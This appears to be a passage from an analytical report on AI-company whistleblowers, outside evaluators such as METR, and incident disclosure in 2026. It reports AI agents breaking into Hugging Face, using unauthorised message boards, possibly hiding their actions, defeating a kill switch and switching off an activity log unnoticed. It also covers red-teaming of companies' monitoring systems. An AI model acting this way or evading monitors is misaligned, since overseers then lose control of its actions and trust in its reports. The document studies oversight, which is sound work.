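Employees who sign an open letter are safer when more of their colleagues sign. For example, a company might be willing to dismiss only five employees over a petition because it needs the rest. Each signatory would then have a 38% chance of being dismissed if 13 signed, but a 0.5% chance if 1,000 did. Amodei's signature further protected Anthropic's staff, since the company could hardly punish them for agreeing with its chief executive. But having many signatories gives less protection to the organisers, whom a company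 can single out, and to anyone it can dismiss on other grounds.

A signature is also less informative when signing carries little risk, and 1,000 signatures are hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. If 2,000 employees saw the petition, half of them agreed with it, but if 20,000 saw it, 95% disagreed, were afraid or didn't bother. A text that 1,000 people at rival companies can all accept will also tend to be general, so Dana could sign it without telling anyone about the 40 missed runs.

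### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent three years in the industry, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a passage quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, he added that executives and senior researchers toned this down for the press but told him privately that they were afraid.

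*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his argument that the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure it operates under, and that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He did not claim that the safety work was fake. In an interview the next day he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His charge of irresponsibility is therefore mainly about taking part in the race, and he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular rule.

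Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, published that interview for Axios under a headline saying that the departing employee "gave up his equity". Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months, and he left two months before then, so he owned none. He kept his shares in OpenAI. Mills does not give the value of the Anthropic shares, so readers cannot tell how much the employee gave up. The loss makes his sincerity more believable, but it is not evidence that his forecast is right.

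Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which answers the suspicion that his warnings of doom were advertising for Anthropic's products. He did have OpenAI shares, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, an accusation unlikely to raise the share price.

Anthropic did not immediately comment. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to NewsBricks' *Anthropic CEO backs AI safety, urges industry to slow down*. He also said that Coxon had not specifically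 criticised Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's statement that "Neither company is acting responsibly".

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that he appeared voluntarily, while Daniel Kokotajlo and former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner testified under subpoena. Coxon told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at AI companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

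New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked the companies' representatives to put a number on the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). One of the bills would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines, but Coxon had not reported any violations.

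### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned at the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

He criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He argued that this approach makes failures inevitable, and cited the Hugging Face hack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He wanted AI companies to use the expertise of industries such as nuclear power and aviation. He also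 wanted new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds much more capable systems.

Fixing failures after they happen works if the company survives the first one and learns from it. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* points out that aviation improved this way, and many people died in the process. Robinson replies that a loss of control over AI could be irreversible. If each launch carried a hypothetical 1% chance of such a failure, 12 launches would carry about an 11% chance of at least one. The argument is much weaker for mistakes that a company can undo, and trying a system on real users may reveal some problems that no laboratory test would.

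OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* also reports that the company was expanding its work with outside evaluators and monitoring models more closely during training to catch bad behaviour earlier. These measures partly answer Robinson's criticism, although it was about the company's culture.

Some readers were more interested in his money. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article from 凤凰网 on the reaction, reports that one commenter wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. This would help readers judge what a resignation had cost, but not whether his argument about a kill switch was right.

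Some employees have resigned publicly over concerns other than catastrophe. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, writing of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and said he planned to study poetry. The same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared the company would break its promises about the ads because advertising gives it a strong incentive to exploit what users confide (Tech Brew, 2026).

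### What outsiders could check

Most of these statements mix facts with beliefs.

| Statement | Kind of claim | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI think it could kill everyone by 2030 (Coxon) | Fact about other people's beliefs | An anonymous survey of staff |
| Staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully (Coxon) | Fact, loosely worded | The companies' code-review records |
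| Humanity will more likely than not lose control (Coxon) | Belief | Nobody can yet; readers can only assess his reasons |
| OpenAI took days to learn that its agents had reached the internet (Kokotajlo) | Fact | OpenAI's logs and alerts |
| Google signed a Pentagon contract while senior policy staff were still reviewing safeguards he had proposed (Turner) | Fact | Dated emails and the contract |
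| OpenAI repairs failures only after they occur (Robinson) | Judgement about a pattern | Dates of known risks, incidents and repairs |

Coxon's first claim has the best public support, because Hubinger confirmed it in his own case and two current Anthropic employees agreed in replies, according to the Associated Press. But people who agree with a famous post are more likely to reply to it, so this doesn't show how common the belief is. Companies hold nearly all the records that would settle the other factual claims.

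OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) notes that each will have to disclose its risks in a prospectus filed with the SEC. Investors and other outsiders could then compare what former employees have said with the prospectus, where misleading statements carry legal liability.

### What the resignations changed

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with it almost at once. The evidence that Coxon's resignation influenced the three chief executives is weak. The essay doesn't mention Coxon, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei attributed his change of mind to the faster progress of AI since the middle of the year and the attack on Hugging Face.

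The executives had also been moving toward supporting a slowdown before September. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic called in early June for AI development to slow or stop, and that Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. Altman wrote that the subject had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Coxon may have affected when Amodei published or how strongly he worded it, but only drafts or internal messages could show that.

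The evidence that Coxon influenced other employees is better. Isaac and Conger found that researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google were discussing his posts, and that many saw the attention the posts drew as a chance to call for more caution. Six people told Isaac and Conger that some workers were now urging top executives to pause. Those workers had mostly held the same views already, so his main effect seems to have been to make them more willing to speak up.

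Coxon also gained access to legislators. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that he testified at Menin's request. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reports that she credits whistleblowers with revealing the dangers of AI to the world. But Menin was promoting her own bills, and OpenAI itself had disclosed that its models were behind the Hugging Face attack.

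### The case against resigning

A cautious employee who resigns can no longer object at launch meetings. Suppose a committee of nine decides on launches by majority vote, and five members usually favour delay. If one of the five resigns in protest and the company replaces her with someone who favours speed, the committee will start approving launches it would have stopped.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its Superalignment team, left in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by late August. Not all of them left over safety, and the industry did not lose all their caution, since Leike and John Schulman, one of the eight, went to Anthropic. Coxon has left the industry.

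People who leave also stop learning what happens inside the company. When Coxon testified, his knowledge of Anthropic was about a month old. In a year, he may know little more about its newest models than outsiders do.

Robinson took the objection seriously. According to Tom's Hardware, he thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but that the pace inside OpenAI made this next to impossible. Hubinger shares much of Coxon's alarm and has stayed. Whether staying is the right choice depends largely on whether managers listen. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring still worked at the company when they did so, and it made no difference. An employee whose objections regularly delay launches loses much more influence by leaving than one whose managers always overrule her.

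Employees who sign a petition avoid the problem because they keep their jobs. For Dana, neither resigning publicly nor signing a petition is a good substitute for reporting to someone who can open her logs. If she resigned, the manager who had already decided to ship would still be responsible for the 40 missed runs, and nobody else on the team might want to repeat the test.

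## AI companies in disputes with customers, rivals and outside evaluators

Employees lose access to a company's logs when they resign, but outside evaluators have been gaining it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both let staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, work on their premises. No American law requires developers to let METR in, so it could lose this access if it offends them. Developers take a similar risk when they disagree in public with a large customer or a government.

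### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

On 28 July 2026 METR published its views on what outside investigators need after an AI system misbehaves. Its list, as The Decoder summarised it, included running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. The next day METR agreed terms with OpenAI for an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, but the terms gave METR only part of what it had listed.

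*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agreement, which set the investigators seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI had asked for the one about whether the test the agents were taking had encouraged them to misbehave. The investigators were not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the company had investigated the attack properly, and they could therefore say little about what OpenAI should have done.

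The inquiry also covered only 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search may have missed agents that used the message board for something else. After the investigators raised doubts about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and the total rose to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers.

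To check whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from their copy of the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Both records came from OpenAI, so this check would catch a careless omission more easily than a deliberate one.

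METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, too much for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Using a competitor's model would have avoided this conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its transcripts.

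OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It withheld some figures and some details of how the research model was trained and used. It also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version contained more than 100. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, except where they noted it in the text. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI published its own account of the attack, which the investigators did not see in advance and had no mandate to check.

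### Why an honest evaluator may soften a report

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that they felt pressure because METR needs good relations with developers and because they worried that their inquiry might deter companies from bringing in outsiders after the next serious incident. This pressure affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

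The developers exert this pressure mainly through their control of access, rather than through money. In *Featured Research*, METR says it accepts no compensation for evaluating models, only access and tokens. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so $400,000 in free model use is small by comparison.

An evaluator may soften a report because it wants to do as much good as possible, even if it has no money at stake. Suppose it expects to carry out eight more reviews at a developer, each with a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw that the developer then fixes. Losing access would mean 0.8 fewer fixes on average. If a blunt report raises the risk of losing access by 25 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.2 fixes. If bluntness makes the developer only ten percentage points more likely to repair the current flaw, the expected gain is 0.1.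 The evaluator would therefore prevent more harm by being tactful. But this calculation omits the effect on readers, who have less reason to believe a favourable report, even an accurate one, once they suspect that evaluators soften their findings.

An evaluator that works with several developers depends less on each one. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If one of the four had shut METR out, METR could have continued at the other three, and outsiders would probably have noticed which company was missing.

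Some measures that developers want would make evaluators more dependent on them. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, and another would have the developer's employees watch them work. The developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Outsiders might also steal secrets from an evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen its key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator confined to one developer would lose all its access if it offended that developer, and staff may be less frank with a minder present.

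### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

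Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits.

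Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted. OpenAI's power in August covered anything not already public.

METR has the highest of three levels of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out:

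| Level | What the evaluator sees | Who decides what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge publicly |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Much the same as the second level |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. A company can reasonably start cautiously with an evaluator it barely knows, but the prospect of better terms gives SecureBio a reason to be tactful when judging Anthropic's work.

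Excluding model architecture could also matter a lot, because some designs make a model's reasoning harder to read. METR may be able to read a model's written reasoning without learning whether the design lets the model do much of its thinking outside that text. If Anthropic's case for a model's safety relied on the written reasoning, METR would need to tell readers that it could not check that part of the case.

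Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess. The company compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or refuse to have them back, and no regulator has required Anthropic to let METR in.

METR's earlier work suggests that mild criticism does not end access. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and METR announced that the staff member had found several new vulnerabilities. Seven months later Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test OpenAI's monitoring in the same way. METR announced on 22 October that the pair had also found new vulnerabilities, and in November OpenAI signed its agreement for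 METR to act as an outside assessor. Both companies may value such findings because they can repair the flaws. A report that a company had misled a regulator would be a harder test of whether access survives criticism.

METR has also developed ways to disagree without a public quarrel. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the full text and assessed the company's redactions, including whether it agreed with the reasons given for them (METR, 2026). For another review, of a section on AI that automates AI research, METR published an original and an updated version because Anthropic was expected to revise its report. An appendix to both versions lists the differences (METR, 2026), so readers can see which of METR's opinions changed and decide whether Anthropic's revisions justified the changes.

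Under these terms, Dana would be better off at Anthropic than at OpenAI, unless OpenAI had approved her to speak to Apollo Research. At Anthropic, she could apparently show METR's team her 40 missed runs as she would show them to a colleague, provided the logs contained nothing from the excluded categories. METR could then ask for the tests of the access controls and publish its view of both. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. More than 200 researchers have also signed a letter to ask that evaluators be protected from retaliation. American law does not yet give firms such as Halden that protection.

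### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

Customers can punish developers too. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. By early 2026 the department wanted to be able to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to fire weapons without human control, and that the law had not caught up with how AI could combine data about private citizens. The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide what the military may lawfully do.

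Both sides argued in public. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic would not give way. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label is for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. Hegseth also said military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic, which put far more of its income at risk than the contract was worth.

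Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for what it had said. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech, partly because the department had complained in its records about the company's hostile manner in the press. If the department had merely disliked the terms, it could have stopped using Claude.

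On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under another statute, while it considered that case. The court gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during a conflict than to Anthropic's financial losses. Both rulings were preliminary, so neither settled whether the government had broken the law.

Within a month of the designation, Judge Lin could compare the department's stated reason with its internal documents, but OpenAI's records on its October dismissals remain private.

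The constitutional protection of speech restricts governments, though, not private customers. If a bank had cancelled its subscription because Amodei criticised it, Anthropic could not have made the same claim. A court victory also could not make the department want to use Claude, so a developer that wins such a case may still lose the customer.

Anthropic's refusal was costly, which signaled that it cared about the two limits. The cost is hard to measure because the dispute also brought in customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. If a competitor accepts looser terms, a developer that refuses a term on principle may lose the business without preventing the use.

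### Criticism and cooperation between rivals

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Jeff Dean, signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. They signed as individuals, and their employers had their own contracts with the department to protect.

Staff at AI developers have also criticised rival companies. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a report on safety testing. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless. Both knew what other developers normally published, and neither depended on xAI for pay or access. Anyone could check that xAI had published no report, so it mattered little that their employers stood to gain if customers distrusted Grok. xAI released a report the next month. The criticism may have hastened this, though xAI could already have been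 preparing the report.

Employees of one AI company normally can't criticise a rival's models in detail because they lack access to them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with this by testing each other's models and publishing the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Because each company could expose the other's faults, both had a reason to be fair, but also a reason to go easy on each other. Readers could not tell from the reports whether either company had held back.

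Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, according to Liberal.gr's Greek news report *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI said that comparing models in this way was standard industry practice. Anthropic still allowed OpenAI to use Claude for safety evaluation.

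The exception for safety testing let OpenAI and Anthropic keep testing each other's models while competing, but safety tests are hard to separate from competitive research. OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models at programming, writing and safety. A test of whether Claude refuses to write harmful code could also show a competitor how Claude handles code in general. Anthropic decides which tests count as safety work, so it could narrow the exception if it disliked the results.

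Developers can also warn each other privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models.

If Dana's company were a member, it could tell the others how its model had switched off the activity log without being noticed. They could test their own monitors within days without alerting attackers, but customers and regulators wouldn't learn about the problem either. A company also benefits from other members' warnings even if it sends none, while each warning it sends reveals a weakness in its product to competitors. Private sharing should therefore work best for threats that affect everyone, such as a new way for criminals to get past safeguards,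 and worst for a developer's own mistakes.

### When companies tell governments

OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September 2026 of an access incident that had occurred in June and that the company had discovered in August. OpenAI therefore took about one to three months to discover the access, and then 10 to 40 days to notify Australia.

California gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI sets a five-day deadline for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither rule necessarily applied to the Australian incident. OpenAI's notice would have met a 15-day deadline only if the company discovered the access on or after 26 August, and it would have missed a five-day deadline in any case.

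A company may have good reasons to wait, since it needs to find out what happened and an early report may be wrong. When Wijk and colleagues examined the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's understanding of it was still changing a month after the events. But a company can report that somebody or something gained access before it knows how, and correct the details later. The affected government can then look for damage in its own systems, which the developer usually cannot inspect.

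The time OpenAI took to discover the access is a different problem, because a reporting deadline that begins at discovery doesn't make a company look sooner. It may even give a careless company a small advantage, since the company doesn't have to report incidents it never finds. Regular outside tests of a developer's monitoring, like those METR and Redwood carried out, could reduce this advantage.

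Companies also report some incidents privately to METR. METR (2026) combines these with published cases to analyse how far AI agents have exceeded their instructions and whether they hid it. This gives the public a fuller picture than companies' own announcements would. But METR can include unpublished incidents only if companies report them, and it cannot make companies warn a government whose systems may be affected.

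These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often companies choose candour. Hugging Face already knew that someone had attacked it when OpenAI brought in investigators, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense became public because both sides wanted support. If a company quietly accepted a customer's terms, or persuaded an evaluator to drop a finding, outsiders would have no dispute to study.
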